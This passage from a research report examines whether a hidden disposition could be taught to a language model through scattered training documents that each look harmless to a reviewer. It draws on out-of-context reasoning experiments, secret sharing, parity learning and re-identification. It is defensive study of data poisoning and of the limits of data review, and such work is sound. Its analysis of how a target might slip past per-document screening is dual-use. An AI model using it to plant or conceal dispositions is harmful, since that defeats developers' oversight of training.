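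*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tested models on invented facts that could not have appeared in their pretraining data. It found that models sometimes generalized better from facts in the prompt than from fine-tuning on them. The study improved fine-tuning by having a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and adding those inferences to the training data. This method would help a model learn a latent, but it would also write the latent out in the training data, where a reviewer could read it.

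### What the training changes

A commenter on the forum post suggested a simple explanation for the results. GPT-3.5 could already represent Paris, or a function such as $x - 176$, and answer questions about them, so training only had to connect a new name to an existing concept.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found evidence for something like this in Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model. They repeated Locations and Functions and added a task closer to a disposition, in which the model learned always to choose the riskier option, or always the safer one, from examples in which neither option was labeled risky or safe. They fine-tuned the model by training only a small add-on to the network. The add-on mostly pushed the model's internal activity in a single direction, which researchers call a *steering vector*. In a model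 trained to choose the safer option, the words most closely associated with that direction included "cautious" and "lowering", along with words for reduction in several other languages. Training a steering vector directly, without the add-on, worked as well or better on these tasks.

Their replication only partly succeeded. When they put add-ons in every layer of the network, Gemma could answer almost none of the test questions about functions and cities. An add-on in a single, well-chosen layer did better, probably because it was less prone to memorising the training set. The team also trained the model to take risks only when a trigger was present. The model followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but it did worse than the original model when asked whether it had such a trigger.

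Acting on a latent and describing it seem to be partly separate abilities. A member of Treutlein's team later checked whether the models that were best at applying a function to numbers outside the training range were also best at defining it, and found a correlation of only about 0.16.

If Wang and colleagues are right, scattered documents mostly lead a model to select something it can already represent. A model might then need less evidence to learn a disposition such as general caution than to learn an unfamiliar mixture of traits. This would also fit the case in which a model mistook Ankara for Istanbul, which is better known and was close enough to the evidence.

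A model can also draw conclusions that the documents do not support. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* and traced both correct and false inferences to the same tendency to associate concepts, whether or not one causes the other. For example, if everyone who drinks Marrow & Finch tea in a set of stories is also left-handed, a model might learn to connect the tea with left-handedness, even if nobody intended to teach that connection.

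### Joining two facts

In Treutlein's tasks, many documents gave evidence about the same hidden fact. A lesson could also consist of separate facts that matter only when combined, and models have been much worse at combining them.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented people. One example said that Russ is married to Hay, and another said that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned both facts and could usually work out where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote down the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though the training data gave the combined answer for 450 other couples.

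The models could combine the two facts when both appeared in the same training document. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one from pretraining. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. So fine-tuning data can lead a model to a conclusion even when one of the facts it depends on is missing from that data.

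Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied the problem in small networks that they trained from scratch on made-up relations. A network could use a fact as the second step of an inference only if it had used that fact as a second step during training. If the fact had appeared only by itself, the network's later layers had learned to output the answer but not to infer it. The problem largely went away in a network that passed its intermediate results through the same layers twice. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested relations such as $a < b$ and $b < c$, from which a model must conclude that $a < c$, and also found that performance depended on how complex the inference was.

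Newer models are better at combining facts. Evans describes GPT-3 as much weaker than recent models at multi-step reasoning, and Ryan Greenblatt reported in 2025 that recent models could combine two or three facts without writing out their reasoning. Splitting a target into different facts may therefore have become more practical since Balesni and colleagues ran their experiments.

### From description to behaviour

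A model can learn that City 50337 is Paris without becoming inclined to do anything in particular, but a disposition has to affect what the model does. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model would act on descriptions in its training data. They invented seven chatbots and described each one without giving examples of its replies. One of them, Pangolin, answers every question in German. After training, they gave the model an English question along with Pangolin's name and checked whether it replied in German.

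Training on 300 identical copies of each description had little effect. The largest GPT-3 model behaved correctly at most 6 percent of the time across the seven chatbots, compared with 2 percent before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. Training on 300 different paraphrases of each description instead raised the figure to 17 percent. Even the smallest models could learn to repeat the descriptions, but larger models were better at acting on them.

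The team then split the information. Some documents said that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answers in German. The test prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant, so the model had to combine both kinds of document. The best model succeeded 9 percent of the time. The split concealed only which company's assistant would answer in German, so any reviewer looking for instructions to speak German could still have removed the descriptions of Pangolin.

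Another of their experiments is closer to the Ostrey diaries. Two invented news outlets published conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of these, the training data also included unsourced descriptions, which agreed with one outlet more often than the other. No document said which outlet to trust. When the unsourced descriptions agreed with one outlet 75 percent of the time, GPT-3 repeated that outlet's version for 92 percent of the other 20 chatbots. It had learned from scattered examples to favour one source, which is a little like an allegiance, although the experiment tested only what it recalled, not how it acted.

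Berglund and colleagues also found that descriptions can affect later training. They trained one copy of LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions and a control copy on the same data without Pangolin. They then used reinforcement learning to train both copies to write film reviews as Pangolin. A review earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and a bonus of 10 for being in German, which the prompt did not mention. The control copy never found the bonus. The other copy was writing in German 88 percent of the time after 500 training steps, and later tended to do so even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The descriptions had made German likely enough to appear in some reviews, and the bonus then reinforced it.

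In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model could instead infer a character from its behaviour. *Abduction* means inferring the most plausible explanation for an observation. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of Pangolin and two other chatbots: Albatross, which gives wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed each model a conversation in which it appeared to have replied in one of these styles, and asked the model for its own name.

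The descriptions of Pangolin, a fictitious chatbot, were enough to make GPT-4o call itself Pangolin 49 percent of the time with no replies to go on. After one or more German replies, it did so at least 84 percent of the time. GPT-4o could not reliably identify itself as Albatross or Axolotl from those chatbots' replies, and GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in seven steps, each using answers with a higher share of words that began with vowels. The answers never mentioned Axolotl, and the early ones, in which 30 to 40 percent of the words began with a vowel, would not have looked especially odd. The model trained on the descriptions reached an average of 50 percent vowel words after four steps, while a model not trained on them needed all seven. Training on the descriptions made the behaviour easier to teach, even though they did not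 identify the model as Axolotl.

At first the model also called itself Axolotl more often. This peaked after the second step, and by the sixth the model was less likely to use the name than before it saw any of the answers. The researchers suggest that it may have been forgetting the descriptions. Meanwhile, its use of vowel words had risen sharply, so an auditor who only asked the model its name could have wrongly concluded that the persona was fading.

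## Secret sharing as a model of splitting a target

In most of these experiments, each document revealed a little about the hidden fact. Cryptographers can split a secret into pieces that reveal nothing until someone combines enough of them. If someone could split a disposition this way, even an ideal reviewer would find nothing wrong with any single document. Whether that is possible depends on how closely a model in training resembles the person who combines the pieces in these schemes.

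### Shares that reveal nothing

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, begins with eleven scientists who want to lock up their papers so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. This would take 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. In Shamir's arithmetic solution, a dealer gives each of $n$ people a number, called a *share*. Any $t$ of them can work out the secret together, where $t$ is the threshold, but any $t-1$ learn nothing about it.

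The simplest case splits a secret bit $b$ (0 or 1) between two people. The dealer flips a fair coin to get a random bit $r$, then gives $r$ to Ann and $r \oplus b$ to Ben. The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

| Secret $b$ | Coin $r$ | Ann's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
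| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whichever secret the dealer chose, Ann gets a 0 half the time and a 1 half the time, and so does Ben, so neither can do better than guess on their own. Together they can recover the secret by checking whether their shares match, because $r \oplus (r \oplus b) = b$.

Karnin, Greene and Hellman (1983), in *On Secret Sharing Systems*, describe the same method for any number of people. All the shares but one are random, and the dealer picks the last so that they combine to give the secret. But losing any one share destroys the secret, a risk they call the "silverfish threat" after an insect that eats punch cards.

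Shamir's scheme tolerates lost shares. It works because two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and so on. The dealer picks a random curve whose height at $x = 0$ is the secret, and hands out its heights at $x = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. All the arithmetic is *modulo* a prime $p$, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by $p$.

Suppose the secret is the day the Ostrey library closes, with Monday as 0, Tuesday as 1 and Sunday as 6, so that $p = 7$ will do. The dealer wants any three of five residents to be able to recover it. Tuesday is 1, and the dealer randomly picks 1 and 3 as the other coefficients:

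$$q(x) = 1 + x + 3x^2 \pmod 7.$$

The five shares are $q(1) = 5$, $q(2) = 1$, $q(3) = 3$, $q(4) = 4$ and $q(5) = 4$. For any curve of this kind, $q(0) = 3q(1) - 3q(2) + q(3)$. Residents 1, 2 and 3 can calculate $15 - 3 + 3 = 15$, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, so the library closes on Tuesday.

If only residents 1 and 2 meet, the most they can work out is that $q(0) = 12 + q(3)$, or $5 + q(3)$ modulo 7. If the missing share is 0, the library closes on Saturday; if it is 1, on Sunday; if it is 2, on Monday; and so on through the week. Each day fits exactly one of the 49 pairs of coefficients that the dealer could have picked, and all the pairs were equally likely, so the two shares don't change the probability of any day.

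Blakley published a different scheme, based on geometry, in the same year. Each person gets a line or a plane that passes through a secret point. As Block (2026) explains in *CS 594*, a university lecture, two lines that aren't parallel cross at a single point, and three suitably tilted planes also meet at one. A single line narrows down where the point is, so in the version in TU Berlin's *Blakley's Scheme and Alternative Constructions*, the secret is only the point's first coordinate. A line that isn't vertical passes through every possible first coordinate once, so it reveals nothing about the secret.

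Karnin and colleagues express perfect secrecy as an equation. If $H$ measures uncertainty, $s$ is the secret and $v_1, \dots, v_{t-1}$ are any $t-1$ shares, then

$$H(s \mid v_1, \dots, v_{t-1}) = H(s).$$

No amount of computing can get around this, since the information isn't there. Much other cryptography depends on problems that merely seem hard to solve, and Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that AI companies have recently found weaknesses in some systems in use. Karnin and colleagues prove that perfect secrecy requires each share to carry at least as much information as the secret itself, so a perfect split can't consist of faint hints.

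### What the recipient has and the learner lacks

Besides the numbers 5, 1 and 3, the three residents need to know which number belongs to whom, that the arithmetic is modulo 7, that Monday is 0, and how to combine the shares. Shamir points out that shares from different curves can't be combined, so a dealer can make stolen shares useless by changing the curve often.

Nobody gives a learner these instructions. A model trained on three diaries, each containing one of the numbers, would have no particular reason to connect them. Balesni and colleagues' models couldn't even connect an invented spouse to a birthplace across two documents without writing out the steps. A learner might have picked up a rule such as XOR in pretraining, but it would still have to infer that the rule applied to these documents.

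Recovering a secret also doesn't give a model a disposition, just as identifying City 50337 didn't. If $b = 1$ meant "favour Marrow & Finch", a model that worked out $b$ would still need a reason to treat it as an instruction.

A reviewer screening training data also differs from a thief who steals two of the Ostrey shares. The thief fails because the third share is somewhere else, but the reviewer has every document and fails to combine the pieces only because they judge each document separately. A reviewer who knew the rule for combining them could do it at least as easily as the learner.

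The most important difference is in how training works. For each batch of $B$ documents, the training algorithm updates the weights $\theta$ roughly as follows:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell(d_i, \theta).$$

Here $\ell(d_i, \theta)$ is the model's error on document $d_i$, the *gradient* $\nabla \ell$ is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Each term in the sum depends on one document and the current weights. The sum describes the Ostrey diaries well because their small pushes towards "closed on Tuesdays" add up.

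Perfect shares don't add up this way. Suppose the training data contains thousands of pairs of XOR shares, each pair made with a fresh coin flip and each share in its own document. A single share has the same distribution whether $b$ is 0 or 1, so for any fixed weights the average push is also the same. But earlier documents change the weights, so a model that had memorised one share could in principle respond differently to its partner. How often this works in practice relates to a well-known problem in learning theory.

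### Learning a parity

Imagine Ostrey has 30 shops and a church bell. The bell rings at noon if an odd number of the shops on a secret list are open. Each diary entry records which shops opened that day and whether the bell rang. A rule that depends only on whether a count is odd or even is called a *parity*. If the list is random, an entry from a day when several shops opened reveals nothing about whether any particular shop is on the list. The entries behave much like shares. Karnin and colleagues arrived at their method by thinking about shares made of random parity checks on a hidden string.

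Anyone who knows the rule can find the list with school algebra. Each entry is an equation, and the standard method, *Gaussian elimination*, solves them by adding equations together to remove unknowns. According to the forum post *The subset parity learning problem*, twice as many entries as shops are almost certain to be enough, so about 60 would do.

A learner that improves its guesses step by step gets no such help, because a nearly correct guess predicts the bell no better than chance. Suppose the list contains the baker, the chandler and the cobbler, and each shop opens on a random half of days. A learner that guesses "the baker and the chandler" has two of the three right, but predicts the bell correctly on exactly half the days.

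The computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced a model that makes this precise. A *statistical query* learner can only query averages instead of seeing individual examples. It might query how often the baker is open while the bell is silent, and it receives an answer accurate to within some tolerance $\tau$. Many learning methods fit this description. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman cite a theorem about such learners in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. If a class of rules contains $d$ members that are almost uncorrelated with one another, then doing even slightly better than chance requires either the number of queries or $1/\tau$ to be at least $\tfrac{1}{2}d^{1/3}$.

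There are $2^n$ parities on $n$ shops, and no two are correlated. With 300 shops, the bound is $2^{99}$, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$, which makes learning infeasible. But it is only 512 with 30 shops, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out learning a parity of that size. Blum and colleagues also proved that asking about small groups of examples rather than single ones doesn't make parities feasible to learn. A reviewer who compared diary entries two or three at a time, and kept only averages, would therefore have the same difficulty as the learner.

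Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, applied this reasoning directly to neural networks. They asked how much the gradient changes when the secret list changes. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of possible rules, all uncorrelated, and $G$ measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights, then the variance of the gradient across those rules is at most

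$$\frac{G^2}{|\mathcal{H}|}.$$

A random parity on 30 inputs is one of about a billion possible parities ($|\mathcal{H}|$), so almost none of the gradient depends on which one is the target. The bound holds for every network design, including larger networks. In the experiments, accuracy fell as the number of inputs rose, and at around 30 inputs the network did no better than chance within a reasonable training time.

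This is strong evidence, but *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that it is not a proof for ordinary training, because an algorithm designed for the purpose could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Getting stuck on a wrong answer is also not the only obstacle. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a type of network in which no false solution of the usual kind keeps training from reaching the parity, but further progress from a half-learned state may still be very difficult.

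Errors in the data make the problem harder, even for someone who knows the algebra. If each record of the bell is wrong with probability $\eta$, then adding $s$ records gives the right answer with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2\eta)^s$. With one record in ten wrong, a sum of ten is right about 55 percent of the time, and a sum of 30 is barely better than a coin toss. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call the difficulty of learning parities with noise a foundational assumption in cryptography. Ordinary text is full of errors, so the learner and the reviewer would probably both miss a target that depended on long parities.

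### Small parities are learnable

Neural networks can learn parities when only a few inputs matter. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network, including small transformers, on parities of two, three or four inputs out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every main design reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its 25 trials. The transformers also succeeded but needed larger batches of examples.

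This is consistent with the earlier bound. If the bell depends on four of 30 shops, there are only 27,405 possible lists rather than a billion, so the gradient can carry far more information about the right one. The number of steps grew roughly as $n^{O(m)}$, where $m$ is the number of relevant inputs, and that is close to the theoretical minimum. The scaling was worse on larger problems.

Accuracy typically stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. The network was strengthening the relevant inputs all along, although its error rate didn't show this. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, and none succeeded unusually early, as some would have if the networks had been searching at random. If a disposition depended on a small parity, a developer who tested for it halfway through training might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the data was safe.

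Real data also tends to be less random than the theory assumes. Suppose the chandler and the cobbler each open only one day in ten. The number open is then even on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82$ percent of days, so the bell rings on 82 percent of the days when the baker opens and only 18 percent of the days when he doesn't. Simple averages now reveal the baker's role. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) proves a more general version of the gradient bound that depends on how varied the inputs are. For one cryptographic puzzle, the bound on the gradient's variance is about $10^{-800}$ at realistic sizes with uniform inputs, but it becomes much looser when the inputs come from a narrower range.

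Another way to make a parity learnable is to teach the intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to predict whether the number of downward-sloping lines in a set of pictures was odd or even. With many pictures, a network trained only on the final answer made no progress in 20,000 training steps. Networks also trained on the slope in each picture did much better in 2,500. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) similarly breaks a parity into a tree in which each step combines two bits, and *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) analyses how transformers learn parities in stages during fine-tuning.

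These steps would also help a reviewer, because a diary entry recording whether an odd number of "the baker and the chandler" had opened would name part of the secret list. In this example, the extra documents that make the rule learnable reveal more than the documents they supplement.

### How close the parity experiment comes

The parity task in *Connecting the Dots* is the closest to secret sharing of the experiments on scattered documents. It has the same structure as the bell example. The variables that a document names an odd number of times correspond to the open shops, and the variables equal to 1 correspond to the shops on the list. But the task has only eight hidden variables, so only 256 lists are possible.

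Each document used four, five or six variables drawn with replacement, so the same variable could appear more than once. Sums of four or six can't determine the values, because changing every 0 to a 1 and every 1 to a 0 would change an even number of terms and leave the sum odd or even as before. Knowing that exactly four variables equal 1 doesn't help, because that would still be true after the swap. A model trained only on even-length sums could learn which variables were equal to each other, but it would need the sums of five to learn which group was the 1s.

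Many of those sums reveal a value directly, because two copies of the same variable add an even number. For example, $A + B + B + C + C$ is odd exactly when $A$ is 1. The following count is this report's own calculation. There are $8^5 = 32{,}768$ ordered ways to draw five variables, and a draw reveals one variable outright if it appears an odd number of times and all the others appear an even number of times.

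| Pattern of the five draws | Calculation | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| One variable five times | $8$ | 8 |
| One variable three times, another twice | $8 \times 7 \times 10$ | 560 |
| One variable once, another four times | $8 \times 7 \times 5$ | 280 |
| One variable once, two others twice each | $8 \times 21 \times 30$ | 5,040 |
| Total | | 5,888 |

In each row, the last factor after the choice of variables is the number of orders in which they can appear. The rows total 18 percent of all five-variable draws. If the three lengths were equally common, about 1,900 of the 32,000 training documents would each have revealed the value of one variable, or roughly 240 documents per variable. Even-length sums also leak information. By the same method, 2,240 of the 4,096 four-variable draws reveal only whether two variables are equal.

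GPT-3.5 still had to infer the cancellation, and the values were never written out. But the training documents were Python code that showed how to compute each sum, so the model didn't have to infer that part of the rule. It could have learned every value from documents that each sufficed alone, without combining equations. Its score of about 80 percent is therefore weak evidence that a language model can reassemble true shares.

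Drawing five different variables each time would be a better but imperfect test. If someone knew that four of the eight variables were 1s, an odd sum would raise the probability that any variable in it was 1 from 50 to 54 percent. Setting each variable by an independent coin flip would keep that probability at 50 percent. A reviewer could easily solve either version, since a few lines of code can solve eight equations in eight unknowns.

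### Shares and clues

Secret sharing shows that a message can be split into pieces that each reveal nothing about it alone. A reviewer who reads a million documents one at a time and finds nothing revealing therefore has not shown that the documents together contain no target. If the pieces were perfect shares, knowing the target beforehand wouldn't help the reviewer, because each piece would look the same whatever the target was.

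Perfect shares are hard for a learner to use because training adds up what single documents contribute, and each share contributes nothing on average. The less each fragment reveals, the more the learner must memorise and combine fragments, which models have done unreliably. Nobody has proved that a large pretrained model can't learn from perfect shares, and the small parities show that such learning is sometimes possible. But a disposition split into perfect shares would be much harder to teach than one split into weak evidence.

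Dispositions also differ from the secrets in Shamir's scheme because some are easier to learn than others. Tuesday is no easier to recover from shares than Friday, but a model may need much less evidence to learn general caution than to learn an unfamiliar mixture of traits. The size limit that Karnin and colleagues proved does not account for such differences.

A story in which someone drinks Marrow & Finch tea is better described as a clue than as a share, because it shifts the odds slightly by itself. A reader who already suspected the target could estimate by how much.

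## Re-identification as a model of splitting a target

One story about tea barely changes the odds, but small changes add up. Privacy researchers have measured how fast this happens in *re-identification*, which means working out whose record is whose after someone has removed the names. Each remaining detail seems harmless because thousands of people may share it.

### Picking one person out of a population

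*k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes how anyone could find the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. A state agency had shared the records of about 135,000 state employees and their families, without names but with birth dates, sex and ZIP codes. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for twenty dollars. Six people on it had his birth date. Three of them were men, and only one of those three lived in his ZIP code.

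Birth date, sex and postcode form a *quasi-identifier*, a set of attributes that together identify a person uniquely or almost uniquely. Sweeney's remedy, *k-anonymity*, requires every combination of these attributes in a published table to appear at least $k$ times. In her example, $k$ is 2 and the table lists eleven patients. It gives only the year of birth and hides the last digit of the postcode, so every patient shares a combination with at least one other.

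Weld's case was not unusual. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) estimated from the 1990 census that the same three attributes probably single out 87 percent of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million. The figure fell to 53 percent when the town replaced the postcode, and to 18 percent when the county did.

Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, found that 61 percent of people were unique in the 1990 data and 63.3 percent in the 2000 data. He lacked the details of Sweeney's method and could not explain why her figure was higher, though he suspected the 1990 data, which give coarser age groups by postcode. His figures are safer to quote because he published enough of his method for others to repeat it. He also found that the share of unique people falls to 4.2 percent when the month and year of birth replace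 the full date, and to 0.2 percent with the year alone.

More attributes soon make up for less precise ones. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98 percent of people unique. Their abstract applies this to Americans in general, but the calculation was for Massachusetts. If a share $p$ of a population of $n$ people has a certain combination of attributes, the chance that a person with that combination is the only one is

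$$(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

For Weld, Rocher and colleagues put this chance at 58 percent. The chance that Sweeney had the right man was higher, 77 percent, because a match can be right even when someone else fits too. If the records had also shown that he had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8 percent, even though plenty of people have five children.

### Counting the candidates

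The general rule is simple multiplication. Suppose there are $N$ candidates, and the target has $k$ attributes that occur independently with frequencies $p_1, \dots, p_k$. The expected number of other candidates with all of them is about

$$N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k.$$

For a model in training, the candidates might be characters it can already represent. Suppose it can represent a million characters, one of whom is a certain lighthouse keeper. Each document mentions one attribute of an unnamed man, such as that he rises before dawn, lives alone, or mends his own clothes. Each attribute applies to a quarter of the characters.

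| Attributes known | Other figures who fit | Chance that nobody else fits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 977 | almost 0 |
| 8 | 15 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 12 | 0.06 | 94% |

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Let $h$ be the hypothesis that the documents describe the keeper, and let $d_1, \dots, d_k$ be the documents. If they are independent, then

$$\log_2(\text{odds after}) = \log_2(\text{odds before}) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log_2 \frac{P(d_i \mid h)}{P(d_i \mid \text{not } h)}.$$

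We measure evidence in *bits*, and each bit doubles the odds. The odds that the man is the keeper start at about a million to one against, or −19.9 bits. Each attribute is four times as probable if he is the keeper as if he is a random figure, so it adds 2 bits. Ten attributes bring the odds to about even, and twelve bring them to about 17 to 1 in favour.

Identification depends on the total amount of evidence, however small each piece is. An Ostrey diary entry that multiplies the odds by 1.05 provides only 0.07 bits, but 283 such entries would provide as much evidence as ten of the keeper's attributes. Suppose a reviewer removes every document that multiplies the odds of a particular target by more than $r$. The remaining documents can still bring the odds from $N$ to one against to even, but this takes at least $\log N / \log r$ documents. With a million candidates and an $r$ of 2, the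 minimum is 20 documents.

The same calculation roughly works for real people. The blog post *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* estimates that postcode, sex and birth date carry 29.7 bits in total, assuming they are independent. The American population is between $2^{28}$ and $2^{29}$, so an average person would share all three with about 0.3 to 0.6 others, which roughly agrees with the census studies.

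### Film ratings and forum posts

In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 unnamed subscribers. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Eight ratings with their dates were enough to find 99 percent of records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were up to 14 days off. Two ratings were enough for 68 percent if the dates were accurate to within three days.

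Their proof is a more careful version of the counting rule. Suppose every wrong record disagrees with the right one on more than a share $\delta$ of the right one's attributes. A wrong record then survives a check on $m$ randomly chosen attributes with probability below $(1-\delta)^m$, so the expected number of false matches is below

$$N(1-\delta)^m.$$

If $\delta$ is one half, 26 attributes are enough to bring this below 0.01 for the Netflix data. The attributes don't have to be independent here, because the randomness comes from which ones the attacker happens to know. The real attack needed far fewer than 26, partly because it gave more weight to obscure films than to popular ones.

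An attacker who knew a handful of a Netflix subscriber's ratings could get the subscriber's whole history. Narayanan and Shmatikov call this an "amplification of background knowledge". When they matched a user of a public film site to a Netflix record, they could guess at his politics and religion from films he had never rated in public.

A model that recognised the lighthouse keeper from twelve attributes could likewise recall that he distrusts telephones, although no document mentioned telephones. Secret sharing differs because combining the shares recovers only the secret that the dealer split.

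The Netflix attack needed tables of ratings. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to do similar work on ordinary forum posts. In one test, they separated the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into those from a large film forum and those from five smaller ones, then tried to match the two sets for each user. With the confidence threshold set so that 90 percent of matches were right, the method correctly matched 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets, and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

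Adding more candidate accounts did little to protect people. In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched profiles on the professional network LinkedIn to accounts on the forum Hacker News. As the number of candidate accounts rose from 1,000 to 89,000, the share of people found fell only from 68.3 to 55.2 percent. The drop was small because the information needed to pick out one account grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so 89 times as many candidates require only 6.5 more bits.

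### Where the counting goes wrong

The keeper's attributes were conveniently independent, and real ones seldom are. A man who lives by the sea is more likely than most to own oilskins and to watch the weather. Suppose his twelve attributes fall into four groups of three. One figure in four has the first attribute in a group, nine in ten of those also have the second, and nine in ten of those have the third. The number of other figures who fit all twelve is then

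$$10^6 \times (0.25 \times 0.9 \times 0.9)^4 \approx 1{,}700,$$

instead of 0.06. Most of the documents repeat what an earlier one had already implied. The same caution applies to the Ostrey diaries, since ten entries by friends who visited the library together are worth little more than one.

Dependence between attributes can also make a combination rarer than it would be if they were independent. Sweeney gives the example of a Chicago postcode that was mostly a retirement community. Neither the postcode nor a birth year of 1954 is rare, but fewer than twelve people under 65 lived in that postcode in 1990, so fewer than twelve residents could have been born in 1954. She concludes that you generally can't predict how rare a combination is from how rare its parts are.

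Language models make this mistake too. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, had models estimate how many people in the world fit the details in a post. One post came from an autistic person with social anxiety. The model o3-mini used the 10 percent rate of social anxiety in the general population, although the rate among autistic people is about 50 percent, which made its estimate of the group five times too small at that step. The researchers' method estimates how common each detail is among people who share the earlier details it depends on. Its best version came within a factor of five of the right answer for 73 percent of texts. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) adopts the method because details in free text depend on one another.

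A single rare attribute can be enough to identify someone. One of the texts that Zheng and colleagues used named a business that only one person could have owned. The model assumed that one person in 10,000 might share this attribute and estimated that 250 people fitted the text, when only one did. In the keeper's case, suppose only one figure in 100,000 ends every piece of advice with a remark about the tide. A document showing this habit provides 16.6 bits of information and leaves about ten other candidates, so a reviewer who read it would have most of what they need to identify the target. The model could still acquire the habit without such a document, but only if it already associated the habit with the keeper and recognised him from his more common traits.

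That depends on the keeper being among the million figures. If he isn't, about one figure will still match all ten attributes by chance, and the learner may settle on him. With twelve attributes, probably no figure will match them all, but about two will match eleven. Narayanan and Shmatikov's method would return no match here, because it accepts the best candidate only if he scores well above the runner-up. Training has no such rule, and GPT-3.5 tended to settle on Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara.

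*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) shows how much re-identification depends on which people a model has already learned about. The researchers generated 822 interviews based on public facts about real people, left out the names, and instructed models to identify the speakers. Three open-weight models correctly named 15 to 28 percent of them from memory. For two of these models, the researchers also looked at the people whose names had appeared in search results before the model searched for them. Without web search, which a model also lacks during training, the two models could identify only 25 and 18 percent of those people.

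A learner might instead assemble a new character from traits it knows separately. It would then get no amplification, because it has no stored record from which to fill in missing traits. If the character has 40 independent yes-or-no traits, there are about a trillion possible characters, and the documents have to supply all 40 bits.

### When examples single out one hypothesis

Counting works when the candidates are separate figures, but some hypotheses include others. Every document that fits the lighthouse keeper also fits "an old man who lives by the sea", so more documents of the same kind won't rule out the broader description. Learning theorists have worked out exactly when a set of examples is enough to single out one hypothesis.

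*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns, 1995) is about a learner that must choose from a known class of hypotheses. A *teaching set* for a hypothesis is a set of labelled examples that fits it and no other hypothesis in the class. In Ostrey, an example might be "closed on Tuesday" or "open on Wednesday", and the target hypothesis might be "closed on Tuesdays only". The size of the smallest teaching set depends on which other hypotheses are in the class.

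| Hypotheses in the class | Smallest teaching set for "Tuesdays only" | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one closing day a week | Closed Tuesday | 1 |
| One closing day or several in a row, Monday to Sunday | Closed Tuesday, open Monday, open Wednesday | 3 |
| Any set of closing days | Closed Tuesday, open on the six other days | 7 |

Some hypotheses in a class are also much harder to teach than others. If the library closes on at most one day a week, one entry can teach that it closes only on Tuesdays, but teaching that it never closes takes seven entries, one for each day. Goldman and Kearns call the number of examples needed to teach the hardest hypothesis the *teaching dimension* of the class, which here is seven.

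Diarists may record only the closures, because an open library is hardly news. Dana Angluin studied learners with only positive examples of this kind in *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages from Positive Data* (1980). Treat a hypothesis $H$ as the set of all the examples that fit it. A *tell-tale set* for $H$ is a finite set $T \subseteq H$ such that no hypothesis $H'$ in the class satisfies

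$$T \subseteq H' \subsetneq H.$$

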